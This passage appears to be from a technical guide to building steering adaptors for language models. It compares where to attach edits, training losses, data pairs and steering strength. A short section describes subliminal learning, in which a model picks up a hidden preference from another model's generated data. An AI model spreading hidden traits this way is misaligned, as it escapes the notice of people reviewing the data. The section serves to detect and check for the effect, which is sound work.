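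For a broad attribute such as positive wording, the output matrix is the simpler place to attach a rank-1 adaptor. Query and key matrices are worth adding if the change has to depend on which earlier words matter. When the query, key, value and output matrices were all trainable in the workshop experiments, the query and key updates contributed meaningfully, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output updates. *MetaSteer* (2026) puts low-rank adaptors on all four matrices in every layer so that a fixed weight change can have effects that vary with context.

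### Before the MLP, after it or after the whole block

An engineer who edits activations has a similar choice within each layer. Adila and colleagues approach it by asking where an edit could best imitate fine-tuning of the MLP. Most current models use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices:

m = φ(hW_g) ⊙ (hW_u), MLP(h) = mW_d

Fine-tuning can change all three matrices, W_g, W_u and W_d. When the changes are small enough to ignore their products (a first-order approximation), changes to W_g and W_u affect the output by changing m, and the change to W_d adds mΔW_d to the output.

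An edit Δh before the MLP also changes m. It matches the first effect if both ΔhW_g ≈ hΔW_g and ΔhW_u ≈ hΔW_u, but it cannot reproduce the second, the change to W_d. Suppose the output of W_d always lies along (1, 0). Fine-tuning can change that direction to (0, 1), whereas an edit before the MLP can change only the output's component along (1, 0). An edit after the MLP can add (0, 1) directly. By this comparison, attaching the adaptor after the MLP is better.

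The layer then adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP through a skip connection. Adila and colleagues recommend editing this sum, which is the block's output. In a Llama 3.2 model, they found that the norm of the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% of the norm of the block's output, and they take this as a limit on how much of fine-tuning's effect editing the MLP's output can reproduce.

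An edit to the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream can change the block's output as much as an edit after the addition, because whatever the earlier edit adds is included in the sum. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect in both places, unless the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it, as Gemma 3 does. Placement matters more for input-dependent edits because it determines what they are computed from. In an extreme example from Adila and Cooper, W_d is zero, so the MLP's output is always zero. A linear edit computed from that output can only be constant, while an edit computed from the whole sum can still respond to the input.

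Editing after the block also has a drawback, because the sum doesn't show how much the skip connection and the MLP each contributed. If the skip connection carries 1 and the MLP adds 2, the sum is 3, the same as if they contributed 2 and 1. An edit after the block receives the same input in both cases, while an edit after the MLP receives different inputs. Adila and colleagues prove that an edit of the sum can closely approximate an edit of the MLP's output when the similarities between examples follow a similar pattern in the two signals.

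They tested the idea with a linear rank-8 edit after every block. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, over six benchmarks of reading, common sense, mathematics and long inputs. LoRA and ReFT also had rank 8, and LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as the other two methods.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
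| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

The post-block edit came close to full fine-tuning with 0.04% of the parameters. It beat LoRA on average with Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma but not with Qwen, despite the consistent advantage claimed in the paper's abstract. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored about two points higher than LoRA on one of the mathematics tests and 1.5 points higher on the long-input test, but 1.6 points lower on Winogrande, a test in which the model chooses between two words.

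ReFT's large deficit is weak evidence about where to attach the adaptor. With Gemma, ReFT scored 27.8% on a mostly four-choice science test where full fine-tuning scored 48.2%, so it had hardly learned the task. It may have needed different training settings. It is also unclear whether the two methods were attached in different places, since Adila and Cooper describe ReFT as an edit before the skip connection, while the 2026 paper credits ReFT with the choice of the residual stream.

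The methods performed almost equally on the instruction-following test, which used open-ended answers. A judge compared answers from adapted Llama 3.1 8B models with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The linear post-block edit won 11.0% of comparisons, ReFT with the same rank and applied to all layers won 10.96%, LoRA 10.5% and full fine-tuning 11.5%, with standard errors of about half a percentage point. The post-block edit had a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where it reached 84.3% accuracy against 81.5% for LoRA.

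Single vectors after every block also did well, averaging 1.7 points below full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. LoFiT, which steers individual attention heads, averaged 9.2 points below, but most of that gap came from Winogrande, where its 48.7% was no better than guessing. These tests show that the end of the block is a good default for learning tasks, but they don't establish that it is the best place to steer an attribute, because none of them measured sentiment, style or toxicity.

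Weight and activation edits can also be combined. A LoRA on the MLP's last matrix changes only the MLP's contribution, while a post-block edit also changes the skip connection's. When trained together, the two edits tend to learn the same directions, so Adila and colleagues forced the edits' outputs to be orthogonal. The combination beat the better of two LoRA adaptors in four of nine tests, by at most 0.6 points, and did worse in four. This gain is too small to justify the added complexity in a first attempt.

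### Adding LoRA adaptors together

An engineer who has trained one LoRA for each attribute can combine them by adding their weight changes, a method called task arithmetic:

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + … + s_nΔW_n

Each ΔW_k is one adaptor's product AB, and s_k is that adaptor's strength. The products have to be added rather than the factors, because (A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) contains the unwanted cross terms A₁B₂ and A₂B₁. Placing the columns of A₁ and A₂ side by side and stacking the rows of B₁ and B₂ gives the correct sum but increases the rank.

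The changes add exactly within one matrix, but the nonlinear steps after it can make the attributes interfere. Ostermann and colleagues list combining LoRA adaptors cleanly as an unsolved problem. More elaborate methods try to reduce the interference. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves sign conflicts, while DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

Kunda and colleagues compared these methods on three styles: answering through an overblown analogy, writing in bullet points, and using grand, archaic language. They trained a rank-8 LoRA for each style on about 10,000 synthetic conversations, then tested every combination. Classifiers found the requested styles 78.2% of the time with plain addition, 78.5% with DARE and 60.9% with TIES, averaged over three models. Plain addition is a sensible place to start. But the researchers chose these three styles to be independent,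 so a pair such as "formal" and "friendly" could be much harder to combine.

### Turning LoRA adaptors into steering vectors

Kunda and colleagues then used the same adaptors to make steering vectors, with a method called First-Order Steering. The method asks how an activation begins to move as someone turns up a LoRA's strength from zero. The steps are:

1. Run a prompt through the model and calculate the derivative of the activation at a chosen layer with respect to each strength s_k, at s = 0. This gives one vector per adaptor.
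2. Repeat this for many prompts and average the vectors for each adaptor. Call the results v₁, …, v_n.
3. Leave the weights alone and add the vectors to the activation, h′ = h + s₁v₁ + … + s_nv_n.

Approximating a LoRA with a steering vector ignores curvature and replaces each prompt's slope with the average across prompts. Suppose a LoRA changes one coordinate to 1 + 2s + 0.5s² for one prompt and to 1 + 4s + 0.5s² for another. The slopes at s = 0 are 2 and 4, which average to 3. The steering vector uses this average and omits the 0.5s² term, so it gives 1 + 3s for both prompts. At s = 1, that is 4, while the LoRA gives 3.5 and 5.5.

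Kunda and colleagues prove an upper bound on each error. The error from curvature is at most proportional to the largest second derivatives and to the square of the strength, so doubling the strength can quadruple it. The error from averaging is small if the prompts' activations are close together or if the slope changes little between them. Small second derivatives keep both errors low. But the bounds apply only to the activation at one layer, and a small error there may still affect the generated text.

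HeRD-Merging therefore adds correction matrices to the sum of LoRAs. Each correction corresponds to a combination of attributes, and its strength is the product of those attributes' strengths. Training first makes the combined model's word probabilities reflect all the requested styles, then sets the size of the corrections to limit the second derivatives as well. When only one attribute is switched on, every product is zero, so any improvement should come from combinations of attributes.

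The table shows how often the classifiers found the requested styles, as a percentage. Each figure is an average across styles used singly, in pairs and all together, so the table doesn't separate single from combined steering. The last three columns use HeRD-Merging.

| Model | Best other steering method, one layer | First-Order Steering, one layer | First-Order Steering, all layers | LoRAs merged into the weights |
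| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 31.3 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

First-Order Steering at one layer averaged 46.4% across the models, or 42.6% without the corrections. AcT, the best established method overall, averaged 30.3%, and the difference in means averaged 27.4%. But nearly all of First-Order Steering's advantage came from Qwen, and on Gemma it led AcT by less than a percentage point. The other methods used settings from their original papers instead of settings tuned for these models and styles, which may have lowered their scores. The classifiers also measured only style, so a broken or irrelevant answer could still count as a success.

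Converting the adaptors into vectors made them much less effective. On Mistral and Gemma, the merged adaptors produced the styles about twice as often as any of the vectors did. The drop was largest for analogies, which on Gemma appeared in 61.5% of cases with the merged adaptors and 0.5% with the one-layer vectors. For bullet points, the drop was much smaller, from 93.2% to 60.1%. Analogies may have dropped more because an analogy has to fit the question, so the model needs a different change for each prompt, and averaging over prompts removes those differences.

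First-Order Steering also requires a trained LoRA for every attribute. It makes sense when the adaptors already exist and someone wants a control that takes little compute and is easy to switch off. For a new attribute, an engineer would do better to try a directly trained vector first.

### Choosing the layer, module and token positions

The best layer depends on the attribute, so finding it requires a search. Wang and colleagues got the best results at layer 22 for risky choices, layer 15 for recognising Tokyo from distances and directions, and layer 2 for a simple function, all in the same model. Kunda and colleagues narrowed the search without training anything. For each layer, they took the squared distance between the mean activations of texts with and without the attribute, divided it by the total variance within the two groups, and chose the layer with the highest ratio. The layer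 where an attribute is easiest to detect may not be the best one for changing it, so it is worth testing the neighbouring layers too.

A very low-rank adaptor may capture more of the effect of fine-tuning in early layers than in later ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured the activation shifts from fine-tuning on three tasks. One direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variance in these shifts at layer 7, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22.

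Adapting more layers sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA on one layer matched or beat LoRA on all layers on the tasks where training worked, and that all-layer LoRA almost completely failed to generalise on two of those tasks. First-Order Steering improved with more layers on Qwen and got worse on Mistral. Adila and colleagues got good results with adaptors at every layer, but they trained those adaptors jointly. Trying one layer first takes less compute, and if it falls short, the natural next step is a jointly trained edit at every layer.

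The end of the block is a reasonable default location for an activation edit within the layer. For LoRA, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix are good candidates for a single broad attribute because both write directly to the residual stream. An adaptor that must learn a more complex change can cover all the matrices, but serving it takes more resources.

Merged weights act on every token, so only separate edits allow a choice of token positions. According to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, ReFT edits only prompt tokens. Attention carries the effect into the reply, and generation needs no extra step. Wang and colleagues edited only the last token before the answer in the risk tasks, and only the code name in tasks about a disguised city or function. These positions suit short answers. If a style has to last for several paragraphs, edits to the generated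 tokens are worth testing as well.

The strength can also vary by position. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained rank-1 edits to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a separate strength calculated for each token from its activation. These edits outperformed existing steering methods, especially among fluent answers. Prompting still did better on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions such as word limits, because one direction was not enough for that task.

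The decision to merge is best left until last, because a separate adaptor lets the engineer try many strengths during development without rebuilding the model. Once the strength is settled, merging makes sense if every request needs the same attribute or fixed combination of attributes. A service that offers several attributes, or lets users adjust them, should keep its adaptors separate, give them similarly low ranks, and edit as few matrices as each attribute allows.

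## Collecting examples and training the adaptor

Training follows the same steps whatever form the edit takes and wherever it attaches:

1. Collect instructions like those the model will receive in use.
2. Get two responses to each instruction, one with the attribute and one without.
3. Freeze the model and insert the adaptor, usually with starting values that change nothing.
4. Choose a loss, a number that falls as the steered model gets closer to the intended behaviour, and adjust the adaptor's parameters to lower it.
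5. Compare different settings on instructions held out from training.

### Writing the pairs

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* trains each adaptor on 72 pairs of answers. It builds on data that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) generated for *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts, such as terms related to online gambling. For each pair, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answers an instruction while working in the concept, and the model to be steered then answers the same instruction normally. At the price Wu and colleagues give, the 72 answers from GPT-4o mini cost less than half a cent.

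One instruction is to name minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The plain response is a list of ten names, while the steered response is a paragraph comparing the houses to slot machines, roulette chips and card games. Most instructions are unrelated to the concept, so the unsteered model would almost never write the steered response.

The original benchmark had 72 responses with the concept and 72 without it, but the two sets answered different instructions. This is enough for a loss that uses only the responses with the concept. The preference losses described below compare two responses to the same instruction, so responses without the concept had to be generated for the instructions in the first set.

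Multiple-choice questions are another common source of pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers often prefer them because symmetrical pairs are easier to generate and the results are easier to score. However, the answer letter may not represent what the model would go on to write. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B whether to keep some buried gold secretly, appended the answer in favour, "(A)", and added a steering vector for seeking wealth. The model still went on to recommend honesty. An adaptor should therefore learn from whole answers if it has to control them.

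The choice of training instructions also matters. For mathematical concepts, AxBench took them from sources such as school maths problems but tested the adaptors on general requests. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* suggests that this mismatch hurt the trained methods, and uses general text instructions for its Gemma 3 experiments.

### Language modelling: make the steered response more likely

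Let x be the instruction, y the plain response and y⁺ the steered response. Let p be the unsteered model's probabilities and p_α its probabilities with the adaptor at strength α. The language-modelling loss is

L = −Σ_t log p_α(y⁺_t | x, y⁺_<t)

where y⁺_t is token t of the steered response and y⁺_<t is everything before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss therefore depends most on tokens that the model finds surprising. Many of these will be the gambling terms, but some will reflect GPT-4o mini's other habits. The loss never uses y, so it has no way to tell which surprising tokens belong to the attribute.

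### BiPO: prefer one response to the other

Bi-directional preference optimisation, or BiPO, uses both responses. Cao and colleagues adapted it from a method for fine-tuning models on pairs of better and worse answers. At each step, training draws a direction d, either +1 or −1, and adds the vector v to the activations with that sign. It then measures how much steering has changed the two responses' probabilities relative to the unsteered model:

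Δ_d = log [p_d(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x)] − log [p_d(y | x) / p(y | x)]

L = −log σ(dβΔ_d), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The constant β sets how quickly the loss levels off. At d = +1, the loss falls when steering helps the steered response more than the plain one. At d = −1, the extra minus sign swaps their roles, so subtracting the vector should favour the plain response.

Cao and colleagues trained on opposite behaviours, such as wanting and not wanting power. On Llama 2 7B, their vectors moved the model further in both directions than vectors computed from activation differences, and MMLU accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. But *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that BiPO did far worse than language modelling on AxBench concepts, and suggests that this is because comparing with the unsteered model keeps the steered response's probability close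 to its original value. This would matter most for unusual behaviour, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming.

A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose the unsteered model gives the plain response a log-probability of −40 and the steered response −120, and training changes these to −50 and −100 at d = +1. Then Δ = 20 + 10 = 30, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.05, down from 0.69 at the start. Its gradient has shrunk to about a tenth of its initial size. The steered response is still e⁵⁰ times less likely than the plain one, but the BiPO loss doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how much the log-probabilities have changed.

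The experiments don't isolate this cause. BiPO also trained at a single strength, while the other losses used a range of strengths.

### RePS: remove the comparison with the unsteered model

Reference-free preference steering, or RePS, compares the two responses under the steered model alone:

Δ⁺ = (w / |y⁺|) log p_α(y⁺ | x) − (1 / |y|) log p_α(y | x)

w = max(log p(y | x) − log p(y⁺ | x), 1)

Dividing by the token counts |y⁺| and |y| keeps a long response from looking improbable just because it has more tokens. The weight w is large when the unsteered model assigns the steered response a much lower probability than the plain one. The term "reference-free" is slightly misleading because calculating w requires the unsteered model's probabilities.

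In the example, w = 120 − 40 = 80. If both responses have 50 tokens, Δ⁺ = 80 × (−2) + 1 = −159, and the loss −log σ(Δ⁺) is 159. BiPO had almost stopped learning at this point, but RePS still has its full gradient. Raising the steered response's log-probability by 1 reduces the loss by 1.6, while lowering the plain response's log-probability by 1 reduces it by only 0.02.

With weights this large, the positive half of RePS is close to language modelling that gives extra weight to the least likely examples. That may be why the two losses learned similar directions for the same concept. The resulting vectors still failed differently at high strength. For positive sentiment at a strength of 40, the RePS vector produced joyful phrases that didn't form sentences, while the language-modelling vector mostly repeated short words such as "is" and "that".

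RePS also trains for suppression. BiPO assumes that subtracting the vector gives the opposite behaviour, but terms related to gambling have no natural opposite. RePS instead removes the part of the activation that points along the vector:

h′ = h − (max(0, h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

With v = (1, −1), the activation (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), where no component along v remains. The activation (1, 2) has a negative dot product with v, so it stays the same. A second preference term, Δ⁻, then rewards the plain response under this edit:

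Δ⁻ = (w⁻ / |y|) log p₀(y | x) − (1 / |y⁺|) log p₀(y⁺ | x)

Here p₀ gives the probabilities with the direction removed, and w⁻ is the same kind of weight with the responses swapped. w⁻ is usually 1 because the model already assigns the plain response a higher probability. The full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), averaged over the pairs.

LoRA and ReFT adaptors don't have a single direction to remove, so RePS trains them with negative strengths instead. RePS scored higher than language modelling in most steering comparisons, but vectors trained by language modelling were better at detecting the concept in a text.

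### Drawing a random strength at each step

A vector trained only at strength α = 1 has to grow long enough to have a noticeable effect. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* avoids this with factor sampling, which draws a new strength from a fixed list at each training step. For vectors in Gemma 2, the list runs from 2 to 20. The learned vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, and the list was chosen so that strength times length roughly matched the typical length of an activation. For LoRA and ReFT, the list runs from 0.2 to 2.

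In an ablation that removed factor sampling, steering scores varied much more between hyperparameter settings. A poor choice of learning rate or batch size therefore does less harm when strengths are sampled. The adaptor may still not have learned what a low-strength response should look like, because the target response was the same at strength 2 as at strength 20.

*DIAL* (2026) provides a different target for each strength. It runs the frozen model with and without an instruction such as "Keep it short", then combines the two predictions for the next word:

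target(w) ∝ p(w | x)^(1−α) · p(w | x, instruction)^α

Suppose the odds of a word against its only alternative are 1 to 4 without the instruction and 1 to 1 with it. The target odds are then 1 to 2 at α = 0.5, 1 to 1 at α = 1 and 4 to 1 at α = 2. Training draws α between 0.5 and 2 and is equally likely to weaken or strengthen the instruction. *DIAL* reports that this sampling was important for fine control. The method needs no written examples because the model's own predictions serve as the targets.

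### HyperSteer: from a description to a vector

Training one adaptor per attribute becomes laborious with hundreds of attributes. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) train a single network that takes a description of the attribute and produces a steering vector. The best version also takes the frozen model's activations on the user's prompt, so the vector can differ between prompts. They trained the network with the language-modelling loss on about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 instructions for each.

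The table gives AxBench steering scores, which combine concept, relevance and fluency in one number from 0 to 2. ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HyperSteer, descriptions not seen in training | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Prompting, same descriptions | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, descriptions seen in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on each concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
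| LoReFT, trained on each concept | 0.722 | 0.777 |

HyperSteer scored higher on new descriptions than ReFT-r1 did on concepts from its own training set. HyperSteer also beat LoReFT on the larger model, but not on the smaller one. It matched prompting only on descriptions from its training set. Each tenfold increase in the number of training descriptions raised the score on new ones by a roughly constant amount.

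For Gemma 2 2B, the HyperSteer network that produces the vectors is about as large as the model it steers. According to the curve that Sun and colleagues fitted to their training compute, HyperSteer takes less computation per attribute than separate ReFT-r1 vectors once there are more than about 280 attributes. Separate adaptors are the better choice for a handful of attributes.

### Overfitting, and tests that miss it

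A flexible adaptor can memorise the responses it trains on. When it does, its training loss keeps falling while its loss on held-out examples rises. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) shows this with adaptors trained to describe a model's internal features rather than to steer its outputs. Full-rank adaptors reached a lower training loss than low-rank ones but a higher validation loss, 1.691 against 1.661 after one pass through the data.

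The low-rank adaptor also developed a gap between its training and validation losses, and the gap widened with each pass. But its validation loss was lowest after the third pass, so a gap alone is no reason to stop training. If the validation loss gets worse, the engineer can stop earlier, lower the rank or collect more pairs.

Held-out examples can also be too similar to the training examples. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a steering vector trained on whole-number inputs did well on other whole numbers, but its predictions for values between whole numbers were worse than always predicting the training average, with an R² of −0.13. A model fine-tuned with LoRA on another model's answers generalised much better. So even the smallest form of adaptor can learn too narrow a rule, and a random split won't reveal it. Some of the held-out instructions should be of a kind missing from the training set.

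### Examples that differ in more than the attribute

Suppose an engineer wants a vector for positive sentiment, but 90% of the positive texts and only 50% of the negative texts are hotel reviews. If one coordinate of the activation is 1 for hotel reviews and 0 otherwise, the difference in means includes 0.4 of "hotel". Adding this vector will make other texts drift towards hotels. When each instruction has both a positive and a negative response, the topic largely cancels out. For this reason, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses contrasting pairs of responses to the same input when the dataset provides them.

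Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, created this fault deliberately. They sorted the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics, then took about 90% of the examples from one topic. The steering score of a vector based on differences between class means fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so it was mostly a topic vector. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583.

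That repair requires knowing the topic. Xenos and colleagues propose another repair that needs no topic labels and instead uses examples of several other attributes. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target examples vary strongly and the other examples do not. This method scored 0.543 in the skewed test.

An engineer may first notice from the output that the features have picked up vocabulary along with the target attribute. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steered film reviews towards formality in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The output repeated "president of the Senate" because the formality features had picked up specialised vocabulary. The remedy was to learn formality from film reviews.

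Pairing removes differences between instructions, but the two responses can still differ in ways other than the target attribute. In the gambling example, the plain response is a list and the steered one is flowing prose full of metaphors. If most pairs differ like this, the adaptor can learn to avoid lists. Asking the writer to keep the format and length of the plain response would reduce these unintended differences.

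### Learning rate and layer

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* tried every combination of two batch sizes, two learning rates, three training lengths, two dropout rates and three layers for its Gemma 2 vectors, a total of 72 runs. Gemma 3 required 168 runs because seven layers were tested. To keep the search manageable, the runs used only three concepts, chosen because their scores tracked the average over a larger sample. Training one adaptor took five to eight minutes.

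The best settings varied widely. On Gemma 2 2B, language modelling worked best with 36 updates to the vector and RePS with 216. Vectors used learning rates of 0.04 to 0.08, but rank-4 LoRA on Gemma 3 27B needed 0.001 to 0.005. LoReFT did badly on that model, and finding good settings would have taken an impractical number of runs. Its low score may therefore be due more to poor tuning than to the form of the edit.

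A bad setting's score differs greatly from those of neighbouring settings. Across three runs of the same configuration with different random seeds, the best steering scores differed by at most 0.05, so much larger gaps are unlikely to be noise. Scores also differed drastically between layers in Gemma 3, so if every learning rate fails at one layer, it makes sense to try the adaptor at another layer before changing its form.

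A plain steering vector's score depends heavily on the set-up. Wu and colleagues trained one with the language-modelling loss, and it scored 0.026 on average, the lowest of all their methods. The same kind of vector, trained with the same loss on the same Gemma 2 models, later scored between 0.57 and 0.79 with factor sampling and a wider search.

Selecting settings by a judge model's scores can be misleading. Leaving out the end-of-response token during training raised the steering score, possibly because the judge gives longer answers higher scores. An engineer should read some outputs from the top-scoring setting before accepting it. Adding more data doesn't always help either. Having another model diagnose failed outputs and write new examples for them brought almost no improvement.

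### Traits of the model that wrote the examples

An adaptor can learn the style of the model that wrote its training examples along with the target attribute. Sun and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B assigned many of GPT-4o mini's responses a much lower probability than its own. In a preliminary test, however, training on Gemma's own prompted responses gave lower scores than training on GPT-4o mini's. Gemma's examples may have been worse, but GPT-4o mini was also the judge and may have given higher scores to text like its own. A judge from another model family would help to separate these explanations, as would a control adaptor trained on ordinary responses from the model that wrote the examples. If the control changes the text in the same way, the change comes from that model's style and not from the attribute.

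In subliminal learning, a model acquires a preference from the model that wrote its training data, even though the data never mention it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, told a model to love an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these sequences with a rank-8 LoRA, and the copy began to prefer the same animal. Training had shifted the copy's activations in nearly the same direction as the original instruction did.

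Low-rank training is particularly prone to subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect grew and then shrank as rank increased, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Before training, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one.

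Reading the examples won't catch such a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained models on faithful paraphrases written by a model that had been told to love an animal. The trained models' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it sometimes rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

The risk is probably small for the RePS data, because GPT-4o mini and Gemma are different models and Blank and colleagues found that the effect rarely transfers between models. The data also has only 72 pairs, far fewer than 10,000 examples. The risk is greater when an engineer prompts a model to write examples for its own adaptor, especially if the prompt includes a persona or other instructions besides the attribute. To check, the engineer can ask the steered model unrelated questions under the system prompt used in training,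 and compare its answers with those from an adaptor whose examples were written without the extra instructions.

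## Setting the steering strength

Once an adaptor is trained, users still have to choose how strongly to apply it. The same strength can transform the answer to one prompt and barely change the answer to another. The coefficient that sets the strength also measures different things in different adaptor designs.

### What the coefficient means in each design

Steering with a vector v, h′ = h + αv, shifts h by α times the length of v. A coefficient of 5 on a vector of length 2 gives the same edit as a coefficient of 10 on a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

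A shift of a given length has less effect on a longer activation. A shift of length 10 is 20% of an activation of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 200. Each block rescales the activation before using it, so the activation's direction matters more than its length. If the shift is at right angles to the activation, it turns the shorter activation by about 11 degrees and the longer one by about 3.

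Activation lengths vary between models, layers and tokens. In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues used vectors of length 1 and searched coefficients from −4 to 4 for Qwen but from −1 to 1 for Llama models. An engineer who records strength as a fraction of the layer's typical activation length can use that fraction as a rough starting value for another model.

For LoRA, α multiplies the weight update, so α = 1 gives the adaptor as trained. The shift αxAB depends on the input x, so its length varies from token to token. With adaptors in several layers, doubling α doesn't necessarily double the total change, because the later adaptors receive activations that the earlier ones have altered.

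In LoReFT, a coefficient λ in front of the edit sets how far the activation moves towards its target:

h′ = h + λRᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Rh′ = (1 − λ)Rh + λ(Wh + b)

In the earlier two-activation example, the first coordinates were −1 and 1 and the target was 2. At λ = 0.5 they become 0.5 and 1.5, and at λ = 1 both reach 2. At λ = 1.5 they become 3.5 and 2.5, so the activation that started further below the target overshoots it more. Affine maps such as MiMiC and AcT work the same way if λ mixes the original activation with the mapped one.

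A fourth option is to choose an angle. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, which keeps the activation's length and turns it until its cosine similarity with the steering direction reaches a chosen value. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and lies 53 degrees from the direction (1, 0), so a target of 30 degrees turns it into (4.33, 2.5). An activation ten times as long would turn by the same angle, which removes the problem of scale. A smaller target angle means stronger steering, but an activation already at 20 degrees would move away from the direction to reach 30.

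In thousands of dimensions, many vectors have the required length and angle. COAST looks for the vector x with the lowest value of

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This makes it costly to move along directions that the model uses heavily. In tests on Qwen2.5-14B, Nguyen and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell closely in line with this cost, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

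| Design | What the coefficient sets | No steering | Full strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering vector | Length of the shift, in multiples of v | 0 | No natural value |
| LoRA | Multiple of the weight update | 0 | 1, as trained |
| LoReFT or affine map | Fraction of the way to the target | 0 | 1, at the target |
| COAST | Final angle to the direction | The activation's own angle | 0 degrees |

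### How word probabilities respond to strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive theoretical predictions for a difference-in-means vector in a simplified model with no attention or MLP blocks. Each context has its own freely trained activation, and the logits are dot products of that activation with the output embeddings. They assume that every word belongs to exactly one concept, that a context contains words from only one concept, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

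Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each word's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_α(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(αM(w))

M(w) is the average log-probability of word w after contexts that show the concept, minus its average after contexts that don't. Suppose "the" has M = 0 and a starting probability of 0.90, "nice" has M = 1 and a starting probability of 0.09, and "wonderful" has M = 2 and a starting probability of 0.01.

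| α | "the" | "nice" | "wonderful" | Both positive words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

As α increases, "nice" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it is a positive word. A word gains probability as long as its M is higher than the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering raises that average, which reaches 1, the M of "nice", at α = 2.25. Above that strength, "nice" loses probability to "wonderful".

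Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every word follows this pattern except those with the highest or lowest M, and that words outside the target concept peak before words inside it. The target concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. This leaves a range of strengths where the concept is common and the model still has several words to choose from. The peaks depend on the context, so the best strength does too.

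The theory also predicts how much steering worsens the model's predictions of ordinary text, measured by cross-entropy, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the actual next word. For small α, cross-entropy increases by about ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. In the example, the increase is 0.0006 at α = 0.1 and 0.0025 at α = 0.2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. This conclusion depends on the assumption of perfect training and concerns text in general, so a steered model can still do better on the task it is steered towards.

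### Very large strengths erase the prompt

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which changes the result at high strengths. As α grows, αv dominates the activation. The final rescaling then removes the extra length, leaving only the direction of v.

In the two-word toy model, v was (1, −1). If the model rescales its last activation to length √2, a common convention for two dimensions, then at very large α the activation approaches (1, −1) whatever the prompt. The logits approach 1 and −1, and the probability of "good" approaches 0.88 instead of 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove more generally that when a transformer is steered at every position, its output probabilities converge to values that depend only on the steering vector. Cross-entropy therefore levels off, usually at a point where the text is useless.

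In tests on 11 language models and 12 concepts, word probabilities showed the predicted peaks, and cross-entropy rose on both sides of zero steering strength before levelling off. A judge model's estimate of how often the concept appeared followed an S-shaped curve in most cases. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent.

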